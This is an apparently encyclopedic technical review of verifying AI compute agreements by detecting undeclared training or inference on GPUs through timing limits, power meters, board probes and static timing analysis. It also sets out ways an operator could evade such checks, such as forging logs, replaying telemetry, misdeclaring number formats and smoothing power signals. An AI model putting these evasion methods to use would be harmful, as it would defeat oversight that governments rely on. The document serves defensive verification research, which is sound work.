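# Detecting unauthorised computation on AI accelerators through timing and side-channel analysis

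## Checking what a chip ran without trusting its operator

Detecting unauthorised computation on AI accelerators means finding out, from outside, whether the chips that train and run AI models did work their operator never declared. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). The physical evidence is how long a task took, how much power the chips drew, and how their power use varied over time. Governments would need such evidence if they limited AI training by law or treaty, because an operator who broke the limit would also control the machines that recorded the breach.

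Suppose an agreement permits inference, in which finished models answer users' requests, but restricts training, which produces new models or changes existing ones. A data centre declares that it runs only inference, and an inspector has to check whether it also runs training. The inspector cannot tell by walking through the building, because both kinds of work run on the same chips in the same racks. The data centre's logs are not reliable evidence either, because its owner can rewrite the software that produces them.

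The *operator* owns or runs the hardware and may want to hide work on it. The *verifier* is an outside party that checks the operator's claims without trusting the operator's software. *Declared work* is the computation the operator says it ran, and *hidden work* is computation that ran without the operator declaring it. Some papers call the operator the "prover" and hidden work "covert compute".

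The threat model specifies what each party controls, and the studies give the operator a great deal of control. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the operator chooses the workload, the values it multiplies, the number formats, the clock speeds and the machine's idle states, while the verifier has the operator's declaration and a trusted power meter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) similarly assumes that the operator controls all software on the GPU but cannot touch the verifier's probe. It does not test an operator who tunes the disguise to evade the verifier's detector. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) also considers a weaker adversary, a cloud tenant who rents GPU time. The tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system or the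 hardware, so a method that works against a tenant can fail completely against an owner.

Hidden work may be added to the declared work or replace it. In their study of power limits, Kimpson and his co-authors assume that the declared work ran, and they say that a power meter cannot confirm this. In a companion study of whole facilities, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) model an operator who replaces the declared inference with a training run.

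### How much, what kind, and was it declared?

An inspector can ask three questions about a chip: how much computation it ran, what kind of computation it was, and whether it was the declared work. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one well may not answer the others.

An operator might declare that a chip spent the day serving model A to users at half its capacity. That declaration could be false in several ways. The chip may have served an undeclared model of the same size to the same number of users, in which case both the amount and the kind of computation match the declaration. It may have served model A for part of the day and trained a model for the rest, keeping the day's total at the declared figure, so that only the kind is wrong. Or it may have served model A as declared and then kept serving it to undeclared customers during hours declared idle, so that only the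 amount is wrong. A test that only checks whether the chip's activity resembles declared work would miss this last case, so the verifier would also have to check when and for how long the work ran.

What the verifier needs to know depends on the rule being enforced. For a cap on total operations, it needs to know how many operations the chip ran, and for a ban on training, whether the chip was training a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that powerful models may be widely deployed only after their risks have been evaluated. To enforce that rule, the verifier must know which model ran, and neither the number of operations nor the label "inference" would identify it.

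### Origins in compute governance

The modern form of the problem goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes verifying compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) Under this scheme, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, detailed enough for an inspector to check that the run would have produced those snapshots. Authorities also track the chip supply chain so that nobody can assemble a large stock of unregistered chips. The scheme relies heavily on the operator being unable to alter the firmware.

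The US soon adopted a rule of the kind Shavit had in mind. From October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold depends on someone other than the developer being able to tell when a run takes place.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider two rival states. They describe *compute accounting*, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a violation to have occurred. One way to check an entry is to classify the work from external measurements such as power draw. They think this would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, but more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to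 the code and could record correctly labelled examples.

Baker and colleagues, in a working paper from the research organisation RAND, split the task into checking that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. They set out six largely independent layers of evidence. One consists of security features built into the chips, two use external devices (network taps and analogue sensors), and three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. In the sensor layer, a trusted cluster repeats samples of the declared work, while power meters or similar instruments test whether the declared uses add up to the total. The paper covers thousands of chips in use over months, not a handful of GPUs. Baker and colleagues think operators could probably circumvent the on-chip and external-device layers until research advances considerably.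 The missing pieces include suitable sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and a way to predict a workload's physical signature from its description. Most of the experiments on hidden work date from 2026 and address some of these gaps.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described the companies as unable to slow down alone. A joint slowdown would therefore depend on each party's ability to check the others.

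### Arithmetic, memory and power

A GPU contains thousands of general arithmetic units that work in parallel. It also has units built for multiplying matrices, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. Language models use these matrix units heavily. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of a large language model's floating-point operations.

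How fast these units run depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number and how the chip interprets them. The published peak of NVIDIA's A100 is 19.5 trillion operations per second for 32-bit numbers on the general units. On the tensor cores, it is 312 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. At peak, the chip can therefore do 32 times as many operations per hour in the fastest of these formats as in the slowest, so an operator who declares one format and secretly uses a faster one can fit more work into the same gap.

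The numbers also have to reach the arithmetic units from memory, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which they arrive. A program that does many operations on each number it fetches is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic limits its speed. If it does only a few, it is memory-bound, and the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. A chip can therefore run declared work continuously and still have spare arithmetic capacity. Kimpson tested one form of cheating that uses this spare capacity to run a training process alongside the declared inference.

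Clock and voltage add another freedom. The usual approximation for a chip's power is

$$P = \alpha C V^2 f + P_{\text{stat}},$$

where $C$ is the total capacitance of the circuits, $\alpha$ the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, $V$ the supply voltage and $f$ the clock frequency. $P_{\text{stat}}$ is the power the chip draws whether or not anything switches. A slower clock lengthens the work and leaves the switching energy of each operation unchanged. A lower voltage does reduce that energy, and by the square: 10% less voltage saves about 19%. Even the values being multiplied matter, since they affect how many circuits switch. Neither a stopwatch nor a power meter, then, counts operations directly. Each gives a quantity that the verifier can convert into operations only with assumptions about format, voltage and data.

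### What training and inference do differently

Training repeats three steps. In the *forward pass*, the model computes its predictions for a batch of examples. In the *backward pass*, the chip works out how each weight should change to reduce the error, which takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari. The *optimiser step* then updates the weights. It does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expect memory bandwidth to limit its speed. The optimiser step appears as a short, deep dip in the supply current of a single GPU.

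A large model trains on many chips at once. In each cycle, which lasts about a second, the chips compute at high power and then communicate at lower power to combine their results. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so the whole cluster stays in step, and the rise and fall in its power draw can be detected far from any single board.

Inference needs only the forward pass, which for a language model has two phases. In *prefill*, the chip can process all of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together, so the phase is brief, compute-bound and high in power. In *decode*, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, and at every step it fetches weights from memory again for comparatively little arithmetic. Serving systems handle many users together through *continuous batching*, in which requests join and leave the group at every step. Each step has its own duration, but the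 mix of requests keeps changing, so Kimpson and colleagues model a facility's decode power as broadband fluctuation with no regular period.

The backward pass and the optimiser step distinguish training from inference. Much of the other computation is common to both. An operator who wants to disguise training can mix in real inference, but this slows the training, which limits how much they can add.

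### What the verifier can see, and who could falsify it

A reading can mislead because someone falsified it, but even an accurate reading can mislead if the operator disguised the work as something else. An outside sensor protects only against falsification.

The simplest evidence is when results arrive. If the verifier sends a task and times the answer on its own clock, the operator cannot forge the arrival time. The operator can still answer late or pass the task to a different machine, but it cannot answer sooner than its fastest available hardware permits. Arguments based on a minimum response time rely on this limit. The operator can, however, forge times that it reports from its own logs. Monfared and colleagues chose response times because their hardest case allows for tampering with both the GPU and the host computer that controls it. In their three milder cases, the host runs in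 a protected environment, the host and GPU share the vendor's confidential-computing mode, or the host is secure but the GPU is not. Even in these milder cases, they present their measurements as indicators of use, not proof.

Rahman and Tajdari read nine on-chip telemetry values from NVIDIA's management library once a second: GPU and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between GPU and host. This can work well for monitoring a cloud tenant, because the cloud provider collects the readings and the tenant cannot tamper with them. However, Monfared and colleagues note that a host with sufficient privileges, such as an operator who owns the machine, can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could also replay readings from permitted work while running something else, and improving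 the verifier's classifier would not help against such a replay. Rahman and Tajdari's results for this adversary therefore assume a hardware mechanism that stops the operator from altering the counters or injecting false data. Kimpson and colleagues say that the tamper-resistant read paths and attested firmware this would require do not yet exist.

A probe attached to a board can take measurements without relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the auxiliary supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second. Falsifying these readings would require interfering with the probe, its cable or its recorder, so the verifier needs physical access, tamper protection and probably a continuing presence on site. The coil does not respond to steady current and there is no voltage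 measurement alongside it, so the verifier cannot calculate the energy used. The readings are therefore much better suited to identifying the kind of work, or checking whether it resembles the declared work, than to measuring how much was done.

A meter on the building's supply needs the least access. An inspector could clamp one onto an input cable of an existing data centre and seal it. Kimpson and colleagues expect such meters to take around ten readings a second, a million times fewer than the board probe, and each reading sums the power drawn by everything the cable supplies. A training rhythm of one cycle per second can still be visible in these readings, but the brief dip during a single board's optimiser step will mostly be lost. Falsifying the reading again means tampering with the meter, but the operator owns the equipment between the meter and the chips, including power supplies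 and any batteries, and this equipment can smooth the signal before it reaches the meter. In their standard set-up, Kimpson and colleagues assume it passes the power through unchanged.

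## What a time limit can rule out

The simplest thing a verifier can measure is how long a task took. A chip can do only so many operations per second, so if the declared work used up most of the available time, little else can have run. Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The declared work really ran on the chip during the *observation window*, the stretch of time that the verifier measures.
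2. The declared work needs at least a known time on that chip.
3. The verifier measured the window with a clock it can trust.
4. The chip has a known peak rate, in operations per second.
5. Therefore, hidden work cannot exceed the remaining time multiplied by the peak rate.

The known time in premise 2 is the *time floor*, the shortest time in which the hardware could finish the declared work. *Slack* is the observed time minus the time the declared work needed. The verifier rarely knows exactly how long the work needed, so it subtracts the floor instead and gets the largest slack consistent with the declaration. If $T$ is the length of the window, $t_{\min}$ the floor and $F_{\text{hid}}$ the peak rate for hidden work, then the number of hidden operations satisfies

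$$C_{\text{hid}} \le (T - t_{\min})\,F_{\text{hid}}.$$

The argument depends on a lower limit on running time. An upper limit, such as worst-case execution time, shows how late an honest result can be.

### The time floor

The floor comes from the roofline model. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, devised it to show programmers how fast their code could run on a given processor. The model allows for two bottlenecks, the arithmetic units and the link to main memory. It connects them through *operational intensity*, the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. If $F$ is the peak arithmetic rate, $B$ the memory bandwidth and $I$ the operational intensity, then

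$$\text{attainable rate} = \min(F,\; B \times I).$$

Dividing the number of operations by this rate gives a time. For work with $C$ operations and $Q$ bytes of memory traffic, $I = C/Q$, so

$$t_{\min} = \frac{C}{\min(F,\; BC/Q)} = \max\left(\frac{C}{F},\; \frac{Q}{B}\right).$$

The minimum time is the larger of the two times, rather than their sum, because a chip can fetch the next numbers while it multiplies the previous ones. Real programs overlap these steps imperfectly, so they take longer than this minimum.

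A verifier has to choose the values in this calculation more cautiously than a programmer would. Williams and his co-authors measured the bandwidth that memory could sustain in practice, but a floor should use the highest bandwidth the memory could deliver. The traffic $Q$ should be the least the task allows, with the chip reading each input once and writing each result once. The floor also has to be calculated separately for each chip model, since the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another (*KernelSight-LM*, 2026).

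Suppose the declared work is to multiply two 8192 by 8192 matrices on an NVIDIA H100, in a 16-bit format. Each entry of the result is a sum of 8192 products, and each product takes one multiplication and one addition. The total is $2 \times 8192^3$, or about 1.1 trillion operations. NVIDIA lists a 16-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the SXM version of the chip. That figure assumes *sparsity*, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros arranged in a regular pattern. Without it the rate is half as high, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a reference page for a university computing cluster. At 989 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic takes at least 1.11 milliseconds. The three matrices occupy about 403 megabytes, which the chip's memory can move in 0.12 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second, so the arithmetic sets the minimum time.

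If the verifier measures 1.5 milliseconds, the slack is 0.39 milliseconds, about 26% of the interval. In that time the chip could do up to 384 billion hidden 16-bit operations, about a third of the declared number, or up to 768 billion 8-bit integer operations, which run twice as fast.

For memory-bound work, the same subtraction can greatly underestimate how much hidden arithmetic was possible. Generating one token for one user with a model of 7 billion 16-bit weights requires fetching 14 gigabytes, which takes at least 4.2 milliseconds on an H100. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes about 0.014 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of the 4.2 milliseconds and could do other work during that time. A verifier trying to limit hidden arithmetic can therefore safely subtract only the arithmetic time.

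### Honest slack

A limit on hidden work does not show whether any took place, because programs with no hidden work also leave slack, often a lot of it. One processor that Williams and colleagues modelled, an AMD Opteron X2, had a peak of 17.6 billion operations per second. Code with an unfavourable mix of operations could reach only 8.8 billion, or 2.2 billion if it also failed to use the processor's parallelism. At 2.2 billion, seven-eighths of a compute-bound program's running time would be slack, although the processor was doing nothing else.

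GPUs have further sources of delay. *Time-Based Roofline for Deep Learning Performance Analysis* (2020) adds a limit for the time it takes to launch each kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. A task made up of many short kernels may never come near the GPU's peak speed. Timing alone cannot show whether the 26% in the matrix example is hidden work or ordinary inefficiency.

### The capacity limit

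Over a longer window, fractions of the machine's capacity are easier to work with, and Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit in these terms. Let $F_{\text{dec}}$ be the machine's peak rate in the declared number format. In a window of length $T$, the machine can do up to $F_{\text{dec}}T$ operations in that format. The *declared utilisation*, $h$, is the fraction of this capacity that the declared work uses.

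The declared work contains $hF_{\text{dec}}T$ operations, so it needs at least $hT$ of the window and leaves at most $(1-h)T$. Hidden work running at its own peak rate $F_{\text{hid}}$ could do $F_{\text{hid}}(1-h)T$ operations in that time. Dividing by the machine's capacity gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{hid}}}{F_{\text{dec}}T} \le (1-h)\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \frac{F_{\text{hid}}}{F_{\text{dec}}}.$$

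The ratio $\gamma$ is the hidden format's peak rate divided by the declared format's. An A100's peak rate is twice as high for 8-bit integers as for 16-bit numbers, so $\gamma = 2$ when the declared work is in 16-bit and the hidden work is in 8-bit. If the declared work fills half of a one-hour window, half an hour is left. In that time the chip can do as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in the full hour, so the limit is $(1 - 0.5) \times 2 = 1$, a full window's worth.

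The table gives the limit for other levels of utilisation, in units of one full window of 16-bit operations.

| Declared utilisation $h$ | Hidden work in 16-bit ($\gamma = 1$) | Hidden work in 8-bit ($\gamma = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

At $h = 1$, the declared work keeps the arithmetic units at their peak rate for the whole window, so any other work that needs those units would make the declared work late, whatever its format. The formula also applies to memory-bound work, which has a low $h$ however long it occupies the chip, because $h$ counts operations rather than busy time.

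These figures use published peaks, which real programs seldom reach. When Kimpson and his co-authors ran their own code on an A100, it reached 247 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 308 trillion 8-bit ones, so $\gamma$ was 1.25. The measured ratio would give a tighter limit, but the published ratio is safer because the operator may have better programmers. In their experiments, they also built schedules that hid 8-bit work by matching the total energy of an honest run. Above about 24% declared utilisation, the declared and hidden jobs no longer fitted into the window at the speeds their code achieved, so a time limit would have ruled out some hidden work that the energy limit alone allows.

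### How full real machines are

The limit is tight only if the declared work uses nearly all of the machine's capacity, and AI workloads usually don't. The common measure is *model FLOP utilisation*, the number of operations a model needs divided by the number the chip could have done in the same time at its peak. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% in steady running for a language model trained on NVIDIA B300 chips, and an average of 18% because of slow restarts. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports medians of about 19% to 21% for training Turkish legal-language models on H100s, in one case on 400 of them. Baker and colleagues say utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% across all kinds of AI work, with about 50% common in training.

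At 21% utilisation, hidden work in the same format could use at most 0.79 of peak capacity, nearly four times the declared work. Some of that capacity is unavailable because chips also spend time communicating, waiting for data and recomputing earlier results, and the Beam figure leaves out recomputation. But a verifier who knows only the time and the declared operations cannot tell how much of the capacity these activities took up.

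The verifier should calculate $h$ from the operation count and the peak of the format used, rather than take it from the operator's utilisation figure, which depends on the peak chosen as the denominator. For example, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures training in a 4-bit format against the chip's 16-bit peak. This is a reasonable way to compare training speeds, but it overstates how busy the chip was, because the chip's peak is higher for 4-bit arithmetic.

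How much slack a verifier can tolerate in a time limit depends on how long the forbidden job would take at that site, so a large site can be allowed very little. If the ban covers undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the former US reporting threshold, a site with 1,000 H100s and a declared utilisation of 20% would need four years to reach the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, or two years in 8-bit, even if it used its spare capacity perfectly. Under the same assumptions, a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 15 days, or about a week in 8-bit.

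Baker and colleagues also propose a version of the argument that allows for ordinary inefficiency:

$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{assumed utilisation}}.$$

If the verifier assumes too low a utilisation, it can miss undeclared work, and if it assumes too high a utilisation, it can cast suspicion on an honest operator. Suppose 1,000 chips run for a day (24,000 chip-hours) and the declared operations come to 20% of peak capacity. If the verifier assumes 20% utilisation, the declared operations account for every chip-hour. But an operator who secretly achieved 40% would have needed only 12,000 chip-hours and could have used the other 12,000 for something else. If the verifier assumes 50% instead, the declared operations account for only 9,600 chip-hours, and an honest operator running at 20% has to explain the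 remaining 14,400.

Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate of utilisation, to prevent efficient operators from hiding work. To avoid accusing honest operators, they suggest using the best utilisation achievable in practice, which is well below the theoretical maximum, and helping operators reach it. Some operators might need a lot of help, since the 2026 training reports give figures near 20%.

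### When the premises fail

The assumed minimum time for the declared work is too high if the operator knows a faster method. The matrix example used the ordinary method of multiplication, but Strassen's algorithm, published in 1969, replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven. One round of it would cut the operation count by about an eighth, lowering the minimum from 1.11 to 0.97 milliseconds if the chip could still run at its peak rate.

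Standard formulas for counting operations do not always give the minimum either. The formula in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* gives 57.9 billion operations per token for one model, about 22% of them for attention, the step that relates each token to others in the text. The formula assumes that each token is related to all 8,192 tokens in the sequence, but a typical language model relates each token only to earlier ones, on average about half the sequence. A program that skips the unnecessary half would do about 11% fewer operations than the formula gives.

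The operator can also misstate how it did the work. Many training programs discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again during the backward pass. If the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from the equivalent of three forward passes to four. An operator who declares this recomputation but keeps the results in memory frees a quarter of the declared arithmetic time. Misstating the number format can free much more. Suppose an A100's declared work would fill the whole window in 32-bit arithmetic on the general-purpose units. An operator who runs the same number of operations in 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores could finish in a sixteenth of the time, leaving 94% of the window free.

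The verifier can't rely on the recorded time if the operator controls the log. If the matrix multiplication and some hidden work together took 2 milliseconds, but the log shows 1.5, the verifier calculates a slack of 0.39 milliseconds when the true figure is 0.89. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes meters on the chip that count clock cycles or other activity, ideally read through a protected part of the processor. Over longer periods, Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with electricity meters on the supply to each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. These meters measure short intervals imprecisely, but they may be precise enough over weeks.

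The peak rate might be wrong too. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip vendor could collude with the operator, particularly if both are in the same country, and understate what the chip can do. The verifier would then underestimate both the time left after the declared work and the speed of any hidden work. If the H100 in the example were 20% faster than its published peak, the limit on hidden 16-bit operations would rise by 77%, from 384 to 681 billion. To check a vendor's figure, the verifier could compare the chip with known reference chips, or take a sample apart layer by layer and scan it. Even an honest specification gives several peak rates. NVIDIA states that sparsity doubles the standard tensor-core rate, so a limit based on the standard rate could be too low if the hidden work is suitably sparse.

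A false declaration undermines the time limit most. The formula subtracts the declared work from the window, so the calculated limit on hidden work falls as the operator claims more. An operator who claims to have used the machine fully gets a limit of zero, even if none of the declared work ran and the chip spent the entire window on something else. A trusted clock does not help, because the declared and hidden jobs could take exactly the same time.

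The operator may even be able to produce the right results. Baker and colleagues describe programs that load precomputed answers disguised as data instead of calculating them, and declared code padded with unnecessary instructions to inflate the amount of work. As a partial defence, the verifier could require the code to be structured like training, with separate functions for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. Code arranged for inspection may run slowly, so the operator might also have to submit a fast version for counting operations. The verifier would then check that both versions give similar outputs.

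A more direct check is to run part of the declared work again, but this would require a mutually trusted data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Re-running the work would show that it produces the declared results, but the declared work may itself contain something forbidden. An operator could smuggle in extra computation through inputs that are supposedly training data, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists preventing this as an open problem. In that case the declared program runs and takes as long as it should, so timing would not reveal the extra work.

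## Static timing analysis and its assumptions

The time floor uses only two totals, the operations a program does and the bytes it moves. Loops, branches and steps that wait for earlier results also affect how long a program takes, and *static timing analysis* accounts for them. It derives limits on a program's running time from its code and a model of the hardware, without running the program, and it can give an upper limit as well as a lower one.

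Engineers use static timing analysis for systems that must respond on time, such as the software in aircraft and spacecraft. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) surveys the techniques. A program's *worst-case execution time* is the longest it can take on given hardware, over all inputs and hardware states, and its *best-case execution time* is the shortest. There are usually too many inputs and states to test them all, so testing can underestimate the worst case and overestimate the best case. Static analysis instead calculates an upper limit that is never below the worst case and a lower limit that is never above the best case. Such limits are called safe or sound.

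No published study appears to have used static timing analysis to detect hidden AI work, so its value for that purpose has to be judged from research with a different aim, in which the programmer wants the analysis to succeed.

### From code to a time limit

The analysis normally starts from the machine code, because compilers rearrange what the programmer wrote. It divides the code into *basic blocks*, sequences of instructions that the processor enters only at the first instruction and leaves only at the last. A *control-flow graph* then connects each block to the blocks that can follow it.

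Every loop needs a limit on how many times it repeats, because one unlimited loop makes the whole running time unlimited. No tool can find these limits for all programs, because that would require solving the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Tools work out the limits for simple counting loops automatically, and the programmer supplies the rest.

The third step is to find upper and lower limits on the time each block takes, which depends on what the processor did beforehand. A *cache* is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and reading from it can be far quicker than reading from main memory. A *pipeline* works on several instructions at once, so one instruction may have to wait for another. The analysis tracks which data must be in the cache at each point and which might be. To find an upper limit, it can treat every access as slow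 unless the data must be in the cache, and to find a lower limit, it can treat every access as fast unless the data cannot be there.

The limits become looser when the analysis loses detail. Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of a loop with 100 passes, where one is slow and the other 99 take half as long. An analysis that assumes every pass is slow gives a limit of 100 slow passes, although the program needs the equivalent of only 50.5. One remedy is to analyse the first pass separately, since it often has to load data that is already in the cache for later passes. *LLTA* (Hölscher, Heider and Chen, 2026) describes this technique as part of an open-source analyser for two simple microcontrollers.

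Finally, the analysis looks for the longest path through the graph. The survey's example is a program with eight blocks. Block A checks whether to repeat a loop, and it can run at most 100 times. Each pass goes from A to B, through either C or D to E, then through either F or G to H, and back to A. If the times are read as clock cycles, A takes 3, B 5, C 7, D 4, E 6, F 8, G 5 and H 2.

The longest pass goes through C and F and takes $3+5+7+6+8+2 = 31$ cycles. Block A runs 100 times, but the last run only ends the loop, so there are 99 full passes. The limit is $99 \times 31 + 3 = 3{,}072$ cycles.

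Large programs have too many paths to list. *Integer linear programming*, which finds the whole numbers that maximise a sum under given constraints, avoids the list by working with counts. If $x_A$ is the number of times block A runs, and so on for the other blocks, the problem is to maximise

$$3x_A + 5x_B + 7x_C + 4x_D + 6x_E + 8x_F + 5x_G + 2x_H$$

subject to

$$x_A \le 100, \qquad x_B = x_C + x_D = x_E = x_F + x_G = x_H = x_A - 1.$$

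The constraints require execution to leave each block as often as it enters. The maximum is again 3,072. If the analysis can also show that C and F never run in the same pass, it can add the constraint $x_C + x_F \le x_B$, which lowers the maximum to 2,775.

Minimising the same sum gives a lower limit. If the block times are exact and the loop always makes 99 full passes, the shortest run goes through D and G each time and takes 2,478 cycles. If the loop can exit immediately, the lower limit is only 3 cycles. A verifier therefore needs to know the minimum number of passes as well as the maximum.

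### What each limit would show a verifier

Let $L$ and $U$ be the lower and upper limits on the declared program's running time, and let $T$ be the time the verifier observes. If $T > U$, either something else ran or the chip stalled in a way the timing model left out. If $T < L$, the declared program did not run in full on the declared chip.

If a step's measured time falls between the two limits, the verifier can't prove whether hidden work ran. Suppose a training step takes 10 milliseconds and the upper limit is 14. The operator can add 4 milliseconds of hidden work to every step without exceeding the limit, which would take up 29% of the chip's time. Each declared step would then take 40% longer, which may show up elsewhere as low output.

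Subtracting the lower limit from the observed time caps the hidden work, just as subtracting the time floor does. If the lower limit is 9 milliseconds, a step that takes 14 milliseconds could contain up to 5 milliseconds of hidden work. Both caps are too low if another program can use the arithmetic units while the declared one waits for memory.

Both limits need to be close to the true time, but an operator with something to hide benefits from a wide gap between them. Real-time programmers avoid code that is hard to analyse, because a loose limit forces them to buy faster hardware or accept fewer tasks. Such an operator would prefer loops with generous iteration limits and branches that depend on the data, since each can raise the upper limit or reduce the lower one. The verifier would have to restrict the code the operator may declare, in effect requiring the discipline that real-time programmers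 already follow.

### The state of GPU timing analysis

A GPU kernel runs as many parallel threads, which the hardware groups into *warps*, usually of 32. All threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time. When threads in a warp take different sides of a branch, which is called *divergence*, the warp executes each side in turn and switches off the threads that did not take it.

Divergence changes the path calculation on a GPU. If the threads in a warp disagreed at both branches of the eight-block program, the warp would execute both C and D, and then both F and G. A pass would take 40 cycles instead of 31, and the upper limit would rise from 3,072 cycles to 3,963. A verifier who used the ordinary longest path could therefore accuse an honest operator. The lower limit would stay at 2,478 cycles, because all the threads might take the short branches, so the gap between the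 limits would grow from 594 cycles to 1,485.

Research on static timing limits for GPUs goes back at least to *On Static Timing Analysis of GPU Kernels* (Hirvisalo, 2014), whose method includes an analysis of divergence. In *Warp-Level CFG Construction for GPU Kernel WCET Analysis*, Jeanmougin, Sotin and colleagues (2023) built control-flow graphs from NVIDIA machine code, identified where threads could diverge, and then generated integer-programming problems from the graphs.

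Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange (2025), in *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block*, call static timing guarantees for GPUs an open problem. They set out the steps of a full analysis and supply two of them. One describes how a single warp alternates between starting instructions and waiting for results. The other combines the warps of a *thread block*, a group of threads that shares one of the GPU's processors, into an upper bound on the block's execution time. Their method does not yet find the possible paths through a program, so they took paths from a simulator. They also left delays from warps or thread blocks competing for memory to future work. Existing methods for whole kernels take the time of each thread block as given.

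### Do GPUs meet the assumptions?

Static timing analysis assumes that the verifier has the exact machine code that ran. NVIDIA GPUs execute only a machine language called SASS, but developers can distribute programs in an intermediate language, PTX. *PipeWeave* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's driver may translate PTX into SASS when the program runs, so the distributed file may not contain the final code. The number of threads is also set only at launch. An operator could meet this assumption by handing over the final SASS and the launch settings, but that would not prove that the chip ran that code.

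Static analysis of real AI kernels is feasible for purposes other than timing. *SentryWard* (2026) tests a static checker on 189 configurations from 12 GPU libraries and compilers, including 77 matrix multiplications and 56 attention kernels. All of them target Blackwell, a recent NVIDIA design. The tool checks for errors in the kernels' behaviour and does not bound their running time.

Static timing analysis assumes a known hardware model, and current GPUs do not meet this assumption. According to *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026), NVIDIA has not fully documented even the SASS language, and a timing model needs much more than the meaning of each instruction. Jeanmougin and colleagues used a public simulator, Accel-Sim, in place of a commercial chip. Its cycle counts are close on average to those of real GPUs, which makes it useful for research but does not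 guarantee that a time limit calculated from it will hold on a real GPU.

Researchers can recover some of the missing values by experiment. *CuAsmRL* (2025), a system that speeds up GPU code by reordering its instructions, inferred from existing code that the chip must wait five cycles after one type of integer addition. A direct measurement differed by one cycle. A discrepancy of about a fifth in a basic delay could matter for a limit used in a treaty inspection, especially in a loop that repeats millions of times. Hölscher and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the caches of even their two microcontrollers. They warn that an error in the hardware model passes unnoticed into every limit calculated from it.

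The verifier could compare the model with measurements, but Wilhelm and colleagues point out that such tests can reveal errors without proving that none remain. A stronger guarantee would require the chip's designer to disclose how the chip works, and the designer may refuse.

**Bounded loops.** AI programs suit this assumption relatively well. Once the matrix sizes are fixed, an ordinary matrix multiplication repeats its loops a fixed number of times. The *SentryWard* tests likewise fix the input shapes and launch settings of each kernel. Loops that wait are harder to bound. Of the 189 configurations, 142 use a type of barrier that makes threads wait for data or for each other, and the length of the wait depends on the memory system. In text generation, the number of tokens in an answer may also be unknown in advance, but the declared output can supply it after the run.

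Static analysis gives a limit in clock cycles, but the verifier needs one in seconds. Converting between them with a single clock speed assumes that the speed is fixed, and GPUs change theirs as they run. In one of their experiments with hidden work, Kimpson and colleagues recorded the clock speed but did not lock it, although they would have preferred to. The median speed over a measurement window rose from 1,275 megahertz with no hidden work to 1,410 megahertz with the most.

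A program of 10 million cycles takes 7.84 milliseconds at the lower clock speed and 7.09 at the higher one. A safe upper limit on running time has to assume the lowest speed at which the chip might legitimately run, so an operator who runs it at the higher speed gains 0.75 milliseconds for hidden computation, even if the cycle count is exact. Locking the clock would help only if the verifier could check the lock without trusting the operator's software. Memory has its own clock, and the analysis would need a fixed speed for that too.

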